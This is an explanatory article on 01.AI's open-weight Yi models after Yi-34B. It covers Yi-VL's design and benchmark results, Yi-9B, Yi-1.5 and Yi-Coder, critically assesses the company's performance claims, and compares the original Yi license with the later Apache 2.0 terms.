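# 01.AI's open-weight Yi models after Yi-34B: Yi-VL, Yi-1.5, Yi-Coder and the change of license

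## What is the Yi family, and how did Yi-VL add images to it?

Yi is a family of language models from 01.AI, a Beijing company that the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023. The company released the first two, Yi-6B and Yi-34B, in November 2023. Over the next ten months it added versions for long documents, versions that accept images, improved general models and models for programming. All of these are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their parameters and run the models on their own hardware. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a network turns input into output. Yi-6B has about 6 billion of them and Yi-34B about 34 billion. The developer of an open-weight model may still keep its training data and training code private.

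Language models process text as tokens, units about the length of a short word or a piece of one. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common in that text. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further on example conversations until it follows instructions. The context window is the maximum number of tokens either kind of model can take into account at once. In the first Yi models it was 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 English words.

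01.AI trained Yi-6B and Yi-34B from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. Young, Chen and colleagues explain in *Yi* (2024), the company's technical report, that they chose the larger model's unusual size to suit the RTX 4090, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 68 GB, but at 4 bits it takes up about 17 GB and fits. This compression lowered the chat model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only slightly, from 73.5 to 72.4. To make up for the modest size, the team used about three times as much text as the standard rule for making the best use of training compute would suggest. The architecture is that of Llama, Meta's open-weight family, with small changes, but none of the parameters came from Meta. The research group Epoch AI places models on one combined scale, and its profile *Yi-34B* ranks the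 model fifth of the 33 tracked at its release and 206th of 253 by 2026.

The dates below, up to May 2024, come from the release log in 01.AI's code repository, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*.

| Date | Models | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| November 2, 2023 | Yi-6B, Yi-34B | Base models, 4K context window |
| November 5, 2023 | Yi-6B-200K, Yi-34B-200K | Base models, 200K context window |
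| November 23, 2023 | Yi-6B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat | Chat models, also in 8-bit and 4-bit versions |
| January 23, 2024 | Yi-VL-6B, Yi-VL-34B | Chat models that accept an image |
| March 6, 2024 | Yi-9B | Base model, an enlarged Yi-6B |
| March 16, 2024 | Yi-9B-200K | The same, 200K context window |
| May 13, 2024 | Yi-1.5 (6B, 9B, 34B) | Improved base and chat models |
| September 2024 | Yi-Coder | Programming models under 10B |

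The 200K models can take in roughly 400,000 Chinese characters at once. 01.AI made them by continued pretraining, which means training an existing base model on more text instead of starting over. In March 2024 it trained Yi-34B-200K on another 5 billion tokens from a mixture rich in long documents. The model's score rose from 89.3 to 99.8 percent on a test that asks it to retrieve one sentence hidden in a long document. 01.AI made Yi-9B by duplicating 16 of Yi-6B's layers and training the resulting model further.

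### From picture to answer

01.AI built Yi-VL by adding an image component to each of its two existing chat models. The component converts pictures into a form the language model can process. The design and much of the code came from LLaVA, an open project by American academics and industry researchers.

Yi-VL has three components, according to 01.AI's model card, *Yi Vision Language Model*. The vision encoder turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers). 01.AI started it from CLIP ViT-H/14, a public network that other researchers had trained to match images with captions. The projection module, a small two-layer network, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens. The language model is Yi-6B-Chat or Yi-34B-Chat.

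Suppose a user gives Yi-VL a square photograph of a bus timetable, 1,792 pixels on each side, and asks "When does the last bus leave?" The software first shrinks the photograph to 448 by 448 pixels, so that sixteen of the original pixels become one. The vision encoder divides the result into 32 rows of 32 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each of the 1,024 patches. In doing so it relates every patch to every other, so the vector for a patch containing a digit can also carry information about the digit's column. The projection module then converts each vector to the length of the language model's own token vectors, which is 7,168 numbers in the 34B version and 4,096 in the 6B.

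The 1,024 positions from the picture and the handful of tokens from the question now form a single sequence. The language model predicts the answer one token at a time, as it would for text alone. A follow-up question goes at the end of the same sequence, so a user can keep asking about the timetable without supplying it again. However, the picture takes up a quarter of a 4,096-token context window.

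In the example, a digit 20 pixels tall in the photograph is 5 pixels tall after shrinking, and the model cannot recover the lost detail. 01.AI warns in the model card that detail beyond 448 by 448 pixels brings no extra knowledge. The model accepts only a single image, so a user who wants it to compare two timetables has to paste them into one picture. It can also describe things that are not in the image, and in scenes with many objects it may misidentify some or give too little detail. Its output is text only.

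The 34B model also became harder to run. 01.AI recommends a single card such as the RTX 3090 or 4090 for Yi-VL-6B, but four RTX 4090s or one 80 GB data-center GPU for Yi-VL-34B. The company had published 4-bit versions of its text chat models but lists none for Yi-VL. Without one, the 34B model no longer fits on the card that 01.AI had sized it for.

### Training in three stages

A vision encoder and a language model that were trained separately represent information differently, so the output of an untrained projection module is meaningless to the language model. 01.AI therefore trained Yi-VL in stages, keeping the language model's parameters fixed, or "frozen", while it trained other parts, and unfreezing them only at the end.

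| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder and projection module | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Language model | Frozen | Frozen | Trained |
| Image size in pixels | 224 × 224 | 448 × 448 | 448 × 448 |
| Image-text pairs | 100 million | About 25 million | About 1 million |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pairs per update | 4,096 | 4,096 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

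Stage 1 used 100 million pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with English captions. The language model took part in the computation, but its weights stayed fixed while the vision encoder and the connecting module were trained for about 24,000 updates. LLaVA, by contrast, trains only the connecting module in its first stage. Young and colleagues say they trained the encoder as well to add to its knowledge and to align it better with the language model.

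In stage 2 the team doubled the width and height of the images, which raised the number of patches from 256 to 1,024. This should help most with small print and small objects. Twenty million of the pairs again came from LAION-400M. The other 4.8 million came from more specialized collections, including questions about photographs (VQAv2), images full of text (LLaVAR), objects to locate from a description (RefCOCO) and instructions in Chinese (CLLaVA).

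The language model's own parameters changed only in stage 3. The data were now questions, instructions and detailed descriptions, which are closer to what a user would type. No single source supplied more than 50,000 pairs, so that no one style would dominate. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was a fifth of its earlier value. Two passes over a million pairs came to roughly 7,800 updates, which is light training for a model that had to keep its skill at conversation.

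LAION-400M supplied about 95 percent of all the image-text pairs, and its captions are in English. Although 01.AI advertised Yi-VL as bilingual, most of its ability in Chinese therefore probably comes from the chat model it was built on.

Training used 128 Nvidia GPUs for about ten days for the 34B model, or about 31,000 GPU-hours, and about three days for the 6B. The *Yi Vision Language Model* card lists the GPUs as A800s, while Young and colleagues write A100s. The discrepancy hardly affects the estimate of effort, because the A800 is a variant of the A100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made for China under American export rules.

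### What MMMU and CMMMU measure

01.AI's main claim for Yi-VL was that it ranked first among open models on two benchmarks, MMMU in English and CMMMU in Chinese. Both consist of college-level questions with pictures.

For *MMMU* (2024), Yue, Ni and colleagues had some 50 students collect 11,550 questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, from music and marketing to clinical medicine and electronics. One question requires identifying which of four intervals in sheet music is constructed incorrectly, and another requires finding a voltage from a circuit diagram. About 94 percent of the questions are multiple choice. The team set aside 900 questions for validation, which developers may use to tune their systems, and 10,500 for the test.

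For comparison, random guessing gets 23.9 percent on the MMMU test questions. GPT-4 gets 33.8 percent from the text alone, so a good part of a model's score can come from knowledge already in its language model. The team also gave the validation questions to 90 college seniors, each working in their own subject with textbooks but no internet. The weakest group scored 76.2 percent and the best 88.6.

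*CMMMU* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) is the Chinese counterpart, built on the same plan, with 12,012 questions in the same number of subjects. Only 64 percent are multiple choice. A quarter are fill-in-the-blank questions, where guessing is nearly useless. Several members of the team, including one of the two corresponding authors, worked at 01.AI, and the paper calls Yi-VL "our multimodal models".

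### First place, for a week

The table compares Yi-VL with some of its rivals around the time of its release by the percentage of test questions each answered correctly. The figures come from Yue and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Young and colleagues.

| Model | Weights | MMMU | CMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (OpenAI) | Closed | 55.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus (Alibaba) | Closed | 40.8 | 36.8 |
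| Yi-VL-34B | Open | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Yi-VL-6B | Open | 37.8 | 35.0 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.1 | Open | – | 34.0 |
| Emu2-Chat | Open | 34.1 | 24.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Open | 33.6 | – |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Open | 32.9 | 31.3 |
| Random guessing | | 23.9 | 21.6 |

By these numbers, 01.AI's claim was true when it was made. Yi-VL-34B led the open models on both tests, and its margin over the older ones was large on MMMU. Even the 6B version beat LLaVA-1.5, which has twice as many parameters. Yi-VL-34B scored slightly higher than the closed Qwen-VL-Plus in English and about the same in Chinese, where the gap of 0.3 points on 11,000 questions is within sampling error. GPT-4V scored well above both.

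These scores are not fully independent of 01.AI. Yue and colleagues mark Yi-VL's MMMU scores as supplied by the model's developers, and 01.AI staff helped to build and run CMMMU. This is no reason to think the scores are wrong, and self-supplied scores were common on the MMMU leaderboard. The *Yi Vision Language Model* card also includes the claim that Yi-VL-34B was the world's first open 34B vision language model. That is true only if 34B is taken as an exact figure, because Emu2, which Zhang and colleagues also tested, has 37 billion parameters and came out a month earlier.

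Zhang and colleagues note that Yi-VL came closer to GPT-4V in Chinese, trailing by about 7 points compared with 14 on the English test. The gap is smaller largely because GPT-4V's score drops by 12 points between the two benchmarks while Yi-VL-34B's drops by 5, though the questions differ as well as the language. In Chinese, Yi-VL-34B scored higher than GPT-4V on art and design, 62.9 to 61.0, but much lower on business, 19.1 to 36.3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker business result to difficulty with calculation and with reasoning from complex conditions, which fits the subject.

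They also attribute the overall gap mainly to multiple-choice questions, but by their own figures, fill-in-the-blank questions account for more than half of it when each type is weighted by how common it is. Yi-VL-34B trailed by 4 points on multiple choice (42.5 to 46.4) and by 17 on filling in blanks (10.4 to 27.4). It could often pick out a right answer from a list but had much more difficulty producing one.

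01.AI based its claim of first place on "data available up to January 2024", but the claim was out of date before that month ended. On January 30, a week after Yi-VL came out, the LLaVA team announced LLaVA-NeXT. LLaVA (2024) reported that its 34B version scored 51.1 on MMMU's validation questions, compared with 45.9 for Yi-VL-34B. On the larger test set, the scores were 44.7 and 41.6. By the time Yue and colleagues published their paper at a conference that year, another open model, InternVL-Chat-V1.2, had reached 46.2 on the test set.

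01.AI lost its lead to LLaVA-NeXT-34B, which used a fine-tuned version of the same base model, Yi-34B. Training LLaVA-NeXT took 1.3 million samples, about a hundredth of Yi-VL's total, and 32 A100s for 30 hours, about a thirtieth of Yi-VL's GPU time. The model accepted images of up to 672 by 672 pixels, which it split into tiles.

The other results in the announcement suggest that the sharper images don't explain the improvement, at least on MMMU. With a 13B language model called Vicuna, the new recipe scored 36.2 on the validation questions, no better than the 36.4 of the older LLaVA-1.5 at the same size. Only the Yi-based model improved greatly. Looking back in May 2024, LLaVA (2024) described Yi-34B as "the leading LLM of that time". It is harder to explain why the same base model did better in LLaVA's system than in 01.AI's, because the two systems differ in chat training, image data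 and resolution.

By 2026, the leading models scored far above the forties. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus leads the original MMMU with 86.0 percent, according to LLM Stats' *MMMU*, an aggregator's leaderboard. Most testers have moved to a harder version. To make it, Yue, Zheng and colleagues, in *MMMU-Pro*, removed the questions that text-only models could answer, added more answer options and placed some questions inside the images. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) uses a four-option form of that test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led it with 90.64 percent on September 1, 2026, and Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model than Yi-VL-34B, scored 83.93 percent. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* lists OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 89 percent. The leaders now score about as high as the best students on the original MMMU, and Vals AI has stopped running its test on new models because the scores are clustered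 near the top.

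## How did Yi-1.5 and Yi-Coder improve on the first models?

The first Yi models were weak at programming, partly by design. The team writes in *Yi* that it did not include extensive mathematics and code in the first training text because continued pretraining and fine-tuning could improve those skills later. The team also promised models that would be better at both, and followed with Yi-9B, Yi-1.5 and Yi-Coder.

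Four tests show how well the first models did at math and programming. GSM8K contains school-level arithmetic word problems, and MATH contains much harder competition problems. HumanEval gives a model the name, inputs and description of each of 164 Python functions, and the model has to write the rest. MBPP is similar, with 974 short tasks from crowd workers. Both programming tests run the model's code on a few test cases and count a task as solved only if the code passes all of them.

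The table gives the percentage solved, from 01.AI's own report. All the models except GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are base models.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.0 | 40.2 | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.1 | 14.0 | 48.1 | 61.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.5 | 11.3 | 30.5 | 47.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.8 | 13.5 | 31.7 | 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 67.2 | 14.4 | 23.2 | 41.0 |
| Yi-6B | 32.5 | 4.6 | 15.9 | 26.3 |
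| Yi-9B (March 2024) | 52.3 | 15.9 | 39.0 | 54.4 |

Yi-34B solved 38 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, while Mistral 7B, about a fifth of its size, solved 50. It was stronger in mathematics, where it matched GPT-3.5 on MATH and beat it on GSM8K, although GPT-4 was far ahead on both.

### Yi-9B: copying layers

01.AI first enlarged its small model, Yi-6B, by copying some of its layers, a method called depth upscaling. Yi-6B has 32 layers, and each token's vector passes through them in order. The team copied the 16 middle layers (12 to 28 in its numbering) and inserted the copies directly after the originals. The resulting model had 48 layers and about 9 billion parameters.

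Inserting layers into a trained network could easily ruin its output, because each layer is trained on the output of the one before it. The team therefore looked for layers that change their input very little. It compared the vectors entering and leaving each layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the copied layers it was close to 1, so a second pass through them barely changes the result. Before any further training, the enlarged model scored 63.0 on MMLU, compared with 63.2 for Yi-6B, and 12.8 on HumanEval, compared with 15.9.

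The team then trained it on about 800 billion more tokens in two stages. Around 70 percent of this text was newly collected, and the second stage contained more code. The learning rate stayed at 0.00003. Each update initially used 4 million tokens, and the team raised that number whenever the model's prediction error stopped falling.

The resulting Yi-9B clearly beat Yi-34B on both programming tests, so 01.AI had been right that it could add programming skill later. Yi-9B also scored slightly higher on MATH, but it was still well behind on GSM8K and on MMLU (68.4 to 76.3). Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so this extra training took about a fifteenth of the compute used to train Yi-34B.

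It is less clear whether the extra layers helped, because 01.AI reports no scores for a 32-layer Yi-6B trained on the same 800 billion tokens. The new text could account for most of the gain.

### Yi-1.5: more text and 3 million examples

01.AI released Yi-1.5, its first models under the Apache 2.0 license, in May 2024. It continued pretraining the whole family on another 500 billion tokens and fine-tuned the chat versions on 3 million samples. The company gives the total pretraining as 3.6 trillion tokens, which matches the original 3.1 trillion plus the new text for the 6B and 34B models. If the 9B model started from Yi-9B, its total should be about 4.4 trillion, and 01.AI does not explain the difference.

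Yi-1.5's standard context window remained 4K tokens. The 9B and 34B sizes also came as chat models with 16K and base models with 32K. These were all far below the 200K of the long-context models from November 2023, so anyone working with book-length documents had to keep using the older versions.

Yi-1.5's 3 million fine-tuning samples reversed 01.AI's earlier approach. For the first chat models, its engineers had used fewer than 10,000 dialogues and had checked and revised every one. In *Yi* they argued against fine-tuning sets with millions of entries, because nobody can examine each entry carefully, and reported that their small set gave better results than public sets of several hundred thousand. Yi-1.5 used at least 300 times as many samples as the first chat models. At one minute each, checking them all would take one person about 25 working years, so people cannot have checked and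 revised most of them as they did before.

01.AI has not explained the change, but its earlier report contains a possible reason. Yi-6B-Chat was still poor at mathematics after fine-tuning, and the team suspected that smaller models need more examples to bring out such abilities.

01.AI has published little else about the data. It calls the 500 billion tokens "high-quality" and the fine-tuning samples "diverse", but does not give the sources, the share of code and mathematics, or who or what wrote the samples. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new text and how much from the fine-tuning.

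### Did Yi-1.5 match Llama 3 70B?

In 01.AI's announcement of the models on Hugging Face, lorinma wrote that Yi-1.5-34B "matches or exceeds Llama 3 70B in benchmarks". Meta had released Llama 3 70B, which has twice as many parameters, less than a month earlier. Elsewhere, 01.AI more cautiously described the chat model as equal to or better than larger models on "most" benchmarks and the base model on "some".

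MMLU scores do not support the stronger claim. *Upload leaderboard_table_20240629.csv*, a table of models that connorchenn supplied for the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, lists scores of 76.8 for Yi-1.5-34B-Chat and 82.0 for Llama 3 70B. The more careful claim is better supported, since Yi-1.5 scores within about a point of two other larger models, Qwen1.5-72B (77.5) and Mixtral 8x22B (77.8). Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, with only 14 billion parameters, scores 78.0. The table does not give sources for these scores. Its 73.5 for the older Yi-34B-Chat matches 01.AI's own figure, so the score for Yi-1.5 may come from the company too.

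Chatbot Arena's users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings for its main ranking. In December 2023, Yi-34B-Chat had a rating of 1110, just below GPT-3.5-Turbo's 1117. Llama 3 70B was a much stronger competitor. LMSYS, which runs the Arena, reported in *What’s up with Llama 3?* (2024) that the model won about half of its contests with the three top models on simple prompts and around 40 percent on demanding ones. The announcement of Yi-1.5 gives no Arena rating, and equal benchmark scores would not guarantee equal Arena ratings.

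Better evidence that Yi-1.5 improved on Yi comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face runs the tests itself. *Adding Evaluation Results*, by CombinHorizon, lists the leaderboard scores for Yi-1.5-34B-Chat. The model solved 23.3 percent of the problems at level 5, the hardest level in MATH, while Yi-34B had solved 14.4 percent across all levels. The comparison is rough because Yi-34B is a base model, not a chat model, but a higher score on harder problems suggests a real gain in mathematics. The entry has no figures for Llama 3 70B.

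### Yi-Coder: a small model for programming

01.AI announced Yi-Coder on September 4, 2024, in a Hugging Face post titled *Meet Yi-Coder*. The model came in two sizes, 9B and 1.5B parameters, each with a base and a chat version. (The 1.5B size is unrelated to the name Yi-1.5.) 01.AI built the 9B model on Yi-9B, released in March, although Yi-1.5-9B had been out for almost four months. It added 2.4 trillion training tokens to the 3.9 trillion already used for Yi-9B, so more than a third of the total came from this additional training.

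The new text consisted of code from GitHub and code-related web pages. 01.AI collected the code as whole repositories, or software projects. A function in one file often depends on definitions in another, and a model can learn such connections only if its training data keeps the files together. The training covered 52 languages, including Python, Java and COBOL, though that count includes data and text formats such as JSON and Markdown.

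The context window grew to 128K tokens, enough for a small or medium-sized project. To test it, 01.AI hid a simple function in a codebase of that length and asked the model to reproduce it at the end, which it did without error. This is a modest test, since the company's own researchers had described a similar retrieval task as relatively easy for long-context models.

The *Yi-Coder* entry in the OSAI Index, a public index of how open AI models are, lists the weights as available. The index's compilers found no training code and no information on the data behind the chat model, and could not determine whether 01.AI had started from the ordinary Yi-9B or its 200K version. The announcement does not name a starting point for the 1.5B model.

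### LiveCodeBench and the problem of contamination

HumanEval and MBPP date from 2021, and their tasks and solutions have circulated online since. A model trained on them may reproduce memorized answers instead of solving the problems, which is called contamination. LiveCodeBench reduces this risk by continually collecting new problems from programming contests and recording when each appeared. Yi-Coder's training data ended in late 2023, so 01.AI tested it only on LiveCodeBench problems from January to September 2024.

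Yi-Coder-9B-Chat solved 23.4 percent of the LiveCodeBench problems it was tested on. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, a model from another Chinese company with more than three times as many parameters, solved 22.3 percent. CodeGeeX4-9B solved 17.8 percent and CodeQwen1.5-7B 12 percent. The lead over DeepSeek is too small to mean much, because the test used at most the 600 or so problems LiveCodeBench then held, which gives a score near 23 percent a standard error of at least about 1.7 points. The lead over CodeQwen1.5 is much too large to be chance.

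01.AI reported that Yi-Coder solved 140 of the 164 tasks in HumanEval, or 85.4 percent. Yi-34B had solved 38 tasks and Yi-9B 64, though those were base models. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives Yi-Coder a slightly lower score of 82.3 percent, or 135 tasks. In the same report, Yi-Coder passed 122 tasks on HumanEval+, a stricter version with 80 times as many test cases (*Seed-Coder*, 2025). So about one in ten of the programs that had passed the original tests contained an error those tests missed.

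On MBPP, however, Hui and colleagues reported the higher score, 82.0 percent to 01.AI's 73.8. This is probably because they used a version of the benchmark from which its makers had removed badly formed tasks.

01.AI also tested mathematics on seven benchmarks, where the model wrote a Python program for each problem and the program's output counted as the answer. Yi-Coder-9B averaged 70.3 percent and DeepSeek-Coder-33B averaged 65.8 percent. These scores are not comparable with Yi-34B's 14.4 percent on MATH, because here the computer does the arithmetic and the model only has to set up the calculation.

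### What 54.1 percent on Aider means

Aider is an open-source tool that lets a programmer edit code by chatting with a language model. Its developers test models on 133 Python exercises from the teaching site Exercism. They say the model receives an unfinished file and an English description of the task, and must write the solution into the file in a form Aider can apply. If the result fails the exercise's tests, the model gets a second try.

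01.AI reported that Yi-Coder-9B-Chat completed 54.1 percent of the 133 exercises (72) and Qwen2-72B completed 55.6 percent (74). The standard error of Yi-Coder's score is about 4.3 percentage points (the square root of 0.541 × 0.459 / 133), so it could easily have scored anywhere from 46 to 63 percent on a different set of 133 exercises. A difference of two exercises is therefore too small to show which model is better. This is still a good result for Yi-Coder, which has an eighth of Qwen2-72B's parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model close to Yi-Coder's size, completed 50 exercises, and luck is unlikely to explain the gap of 22.

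### The missing rivals

01.AI claimed that Yi-Coder-9B beat other models under 10 billion parameters and performed on a par with DeepSeek-Coder-33B. DeepSeek had already released a newer generation, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, in two sizes in June 2024, but the text of 01.AI's September announcement does not mention it.

The larger DeepSeek-Coder-V2 model has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion for each token. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports that it scored 90.2 percent on HumanEval's Python tasks, so 01.AI's statement that Yi-Coder's 85.4 percent surpassed "other code LLMs" holds only for the models 01.AI chose to compare. The announcement also called Yi-Coder the first open code model to pass 50 percent on CRUXEval-O, a test of predicting a piece of code's output. When Hui and colleagues let the models reason step by step, Yi-Coder scored 55.6 percent and the larger DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored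 75.1.

The smaller DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion at a time, was a closer match for Yi-Coder. Yi-Coder scored only slightly higher, with 54.1 percent to 52.6 on Aider and 17.2 to 16.3 on recent LiveCodeBench problems.

Yi-Coder held its place among the small models for two weeks, until Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on September 18 (Epoch AI, *Qwen2.5-Coder (7B)*). The table shows the percentage of problems that the chat version of each model solved. The last row comes from *FullStack Bench* (2024), a ByteDance test with 3,374 problems in 16 programming languages, and the other rows come from Hui and colleagues.

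| Test | Yi-Coder-9B | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 82.3 | 81.1 | 88.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 74.4 | 75.0 | 84.1 |
| MBPP | 82.0 | 80.4 | 83.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, July–September 2024 | 17.2 | 21.3 | 18.2 |
| Aider, two tries | 54.1 | 54.5 | 68.4 |
| FullStack Bench | 47.1 | 48.6 | 48.0 |

01.AI's claim for Yi-Coder holds up against DeepSeek-Coder-33B. The two models score close to each other on every benchmark except LiveCodeBench, where DeepSeek leads on problems from a shorter period than the one 01.AI used. Yi-Coder was more practical to run because at 16 bits per parameter it takes up about 18 GB and fits on a single RTX 4090, while the DeepSeek model needs about 66 GB.

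Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is ahead of Yi-Coder in every row, most clearly on Aider, where it completed 91 exercises to Yi-Coder's 72. Most of these figures come from Qwen's developers, but their Aider score for Yi-Coder matches 01.AI's. Their report gives two LiveCodeBench scores for Qwen's 7B model, 37.6 percent in the text and 18.2 percent in the table. The lower score is more plausible because the 14B version scored 23.4 percent.

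The gap is much smaller on ByteDance's test, less than a point. Its makers had removed problems that six chosen models all solved. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-33B were among the six, so the filter probably lowered their scores slightly relative to Yi-Coder's. Yi-Coder scored 49.7 percent on desktop and web development problems, about the same as GPT-4o, but trailed Qwen by 7 points on advanced programming.

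A later comparison on code completion at the Chinese messaging service WeChat also had mixed results. *A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion* (2025) gives two scores for each of ten set-ups. Yi-Coder-9B beat Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the first score in nine set-ups but lost on the second in all ten. By June 2025, small models had improved further. *Seed-Coder* reports 77.4 percent on HumanEval for a new 8B base model, compared with 72.0 percent for the base Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

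## What did the Yi license restrict, and what changed with Apache 2.0?

Until May 2024, users of Yi models had to accept a license written by 01.AI. The Yi license allowed free use in research, but it restricted what the models could be used for and required businesses to get permission. 01.AI then switched to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that permits commercial use, modification and redistribution, with few conditions and no limits on purpose.

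### Two agreements for the first models

01.AI finalized the old terms on November 23, 2023, in two documents. The *Yi Series Models Community License Agreement* (2023), or Yi license, applied to all users, who accepted it by using a model. Businesses also needed the Yi commercial agreement, which 01.AI published with its registration form as the *Yi Model Commercial License Application* (2023). Both were free of charge.

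The Yi license covered copyright but not patents, and 01.AI could revoke it. Users could not sublicense the models, meaning they could not grant their own rights to someone else. They could not use the models for military or unlawful purposes, and they had to respect "social ethics and moral standards". Forbidden uses included promoting terrorism, pornography and spreading harmful false information. Mainland Chinese law governed the agreement, and users abroad had to obey that law as well as their own. Any lawsuit had to be filed in the court where 01.AI is based. If someone sued 01.AI over what a user had done with a model, 01.AI could make that user pay.

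The license also defined derivative models broadly. The definition covered fine-tuned versions of Yi-34B, which contain a modified copy of its parameters. It also covered any model trained on text generated by Yi with the aim of reaching similar performance, even if that model contained none of Yi's parameters. Developers often train models on generated text because it costs much less than text by human writers.

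A business could easily get the commercial agreement by submitting a form with its contact details, the models it wanted and a short description of the planned use. Permission began as soon as it sent the form. But any product built on Yi had to add "substantial additional functionality" to the model, so a business could not simply resell access to Yi-34B. It also could not use Yi to develop a similar, competing product.

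The business also had to write to 01.AI every two years to say it wanted to continue, or its permission ended automatically. 01.AI could end the permission earlier if the business broke the terms or joined a lawsuit against 01.AI over the models, or if 01.AI judged that the law required it. Whichever way the permission ended, the business then had to stop using Yi and everything derived from it, and destroy all its copies.

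### The earlier version, and why some reports said "Apache"

01.AI added a license file to the Yi-34B repository on November 1, 2023, and revised it on November 2, the day it released the model. Version 2.0 followed on November 4. The edit that introduced it, *Update LICENSE version* (2023), changed only the version number and date, so the terms were older and probably go back to the release.

Most of version 2.0, the *Yi Series Models License Agreement* (2023), matches the later text word for word. The main difference is that, under version 2.0, a business had to contact 01.AI in advance and obtain written authorization for commercial use. 01.AI could refuse or not answer. The November 23 version removed that uncertainty and made permission easier to get, but it was more restrictive, at least on paper, because it brought in the commercial agreement, with its ban on competing products and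 its two-year notices. Version 2.0 had no such rules, although 01.AI could have set conditions in each authorization.

Some press reports nevertheless described the first models as Apache-licensed. The technology news site The Decoder reported that developers could use them under Apache 2.0 and called it "a bit puzzling" that commercial users had to apply, since Apache 2.0 already allows commercial use.

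01.AI used different licenses for its code and its models. According to *Sync README*, a copy of the company's documentation from that month, Apache 2.0 covered the source code in the repository, while all use of the models had to follow the separate model agreement. The code was mainly short programs for running and fine-tuning the models. The repository's "LICENSE" file contained the Apache text, and the model terms were in another file, so a reporter could easily have thought the Apache license covered everything.

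### The change in May 2024

01.AI released Yi-1.5 under Apache 2.0 on May 13, 2024, and the older models followed later that month. On May 30, an automatic copy from 01.AI's main code repository replaced the license file in Yi-6B's repository with the Apache text. The same update reached Yi-34B and Yi-34B-200K.

The update to Yi-6B changed only the license file and the documentation. Someone who had downloaded the model in 2023 already had the parameters that 01.AI was now offering under Apache 2.0, and could presumably use them under the new license without downloading them again.

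01.AI could relicense its own models but not what other people had added to them, so its staff asked the many developers who had labeled their derivative models with the Yi license to switch. In *update license in readme.md*, Chen-01AI told one developer that all Yi models were now under Apache 2.0 and proposed the new label. Chen-01AI (2024) proposed a similar change to a MindsAndCompany model on June 25, in *Update README.md with license information*. Another developer had made so many derivatives that Chen asked, in a request with the same title, whether separate requests for each would flood their inbox.

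These were requests from 01.AI, usually worded "we kindly advise", and several developers accepted. One of them, Suparious, replied to *Update README.md with license information* that the model's author did not seem to have switched yet, although the source model had. A derivative's license label can therefore change before all the permissions it depends on have been granted, so anyone who builds on a model with several makers needs to check each maker's terms.

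01.AI said it changed the license because Apache 2.0 allows freer and more flexible use and distribution, "promoting open collaboration and innovation". Two other possible motives fit the timing, though 01.AI cited neither in its requests to developers. Users had publicly asked for a standard license, and one told the company that some people avoided Yi because of its terms. By then 01.AI was also selling access to Yi-Large, a stronger model that it kept closed, so it had less to lose if competitors built on the open ones.

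The table compares the terms that applied from November 23, 2023 with Apache 2.0.

| | Yi license and commercial agreement | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Free after registration, but no competing products, and only with substantial added functionality | Free, with no registration |
| Revocability | 01.AI could revoke the Yi license; commercial permission lapsed without a notice every two years | Permanent and irrevocable copyright license |
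| Sublicensing | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Patents | No patent license | Patent license, which ends for anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent |
| Limits on purpose | No military, unlawful or unethical use | None |
| Attribution | Name 01.AI as the source, describe changes, pass on the agreement | Pass on the license, mark changed files, keep existing notices |
| Governing law | Mainland China | None specified |
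| Claims against 01.AI over a user's actions | User must defend and compensate 01.AI | No such duty |

"Irrevocable" means 01.AI cannot withdraw the permission from people who follow the license. It can still stop offering the files or choose other terms for future models.

### One firm under both sets of terms

Suppose a software firm wants to sell two models. It makes the first, Helpdesk-34B, by fine-tuning Yi-34B on customer-service conversations. It then uses Helpdesk-34B to generate 200,000 sample conversations and trains the second on them. This second model, Helpdesk-Mini, is a small model built on another company's base model.

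Under the old terms, the firm first has to register. Helpdesk-34B is a derivative, so the firm must also name 01.AI as the source, describe its changes and give every customer a copy of the Yi license. If it builds the model into a complete help-desk product, with ticketing and customer records, it probably meets the requirement for added functionality. Selling Helpdesk-34B as a model to download probably doesn't meet that requirement, and may also count as offering a competing product. A customer that runs the model on its own servers may have to register too, because the firm cannot sublicense its rights.

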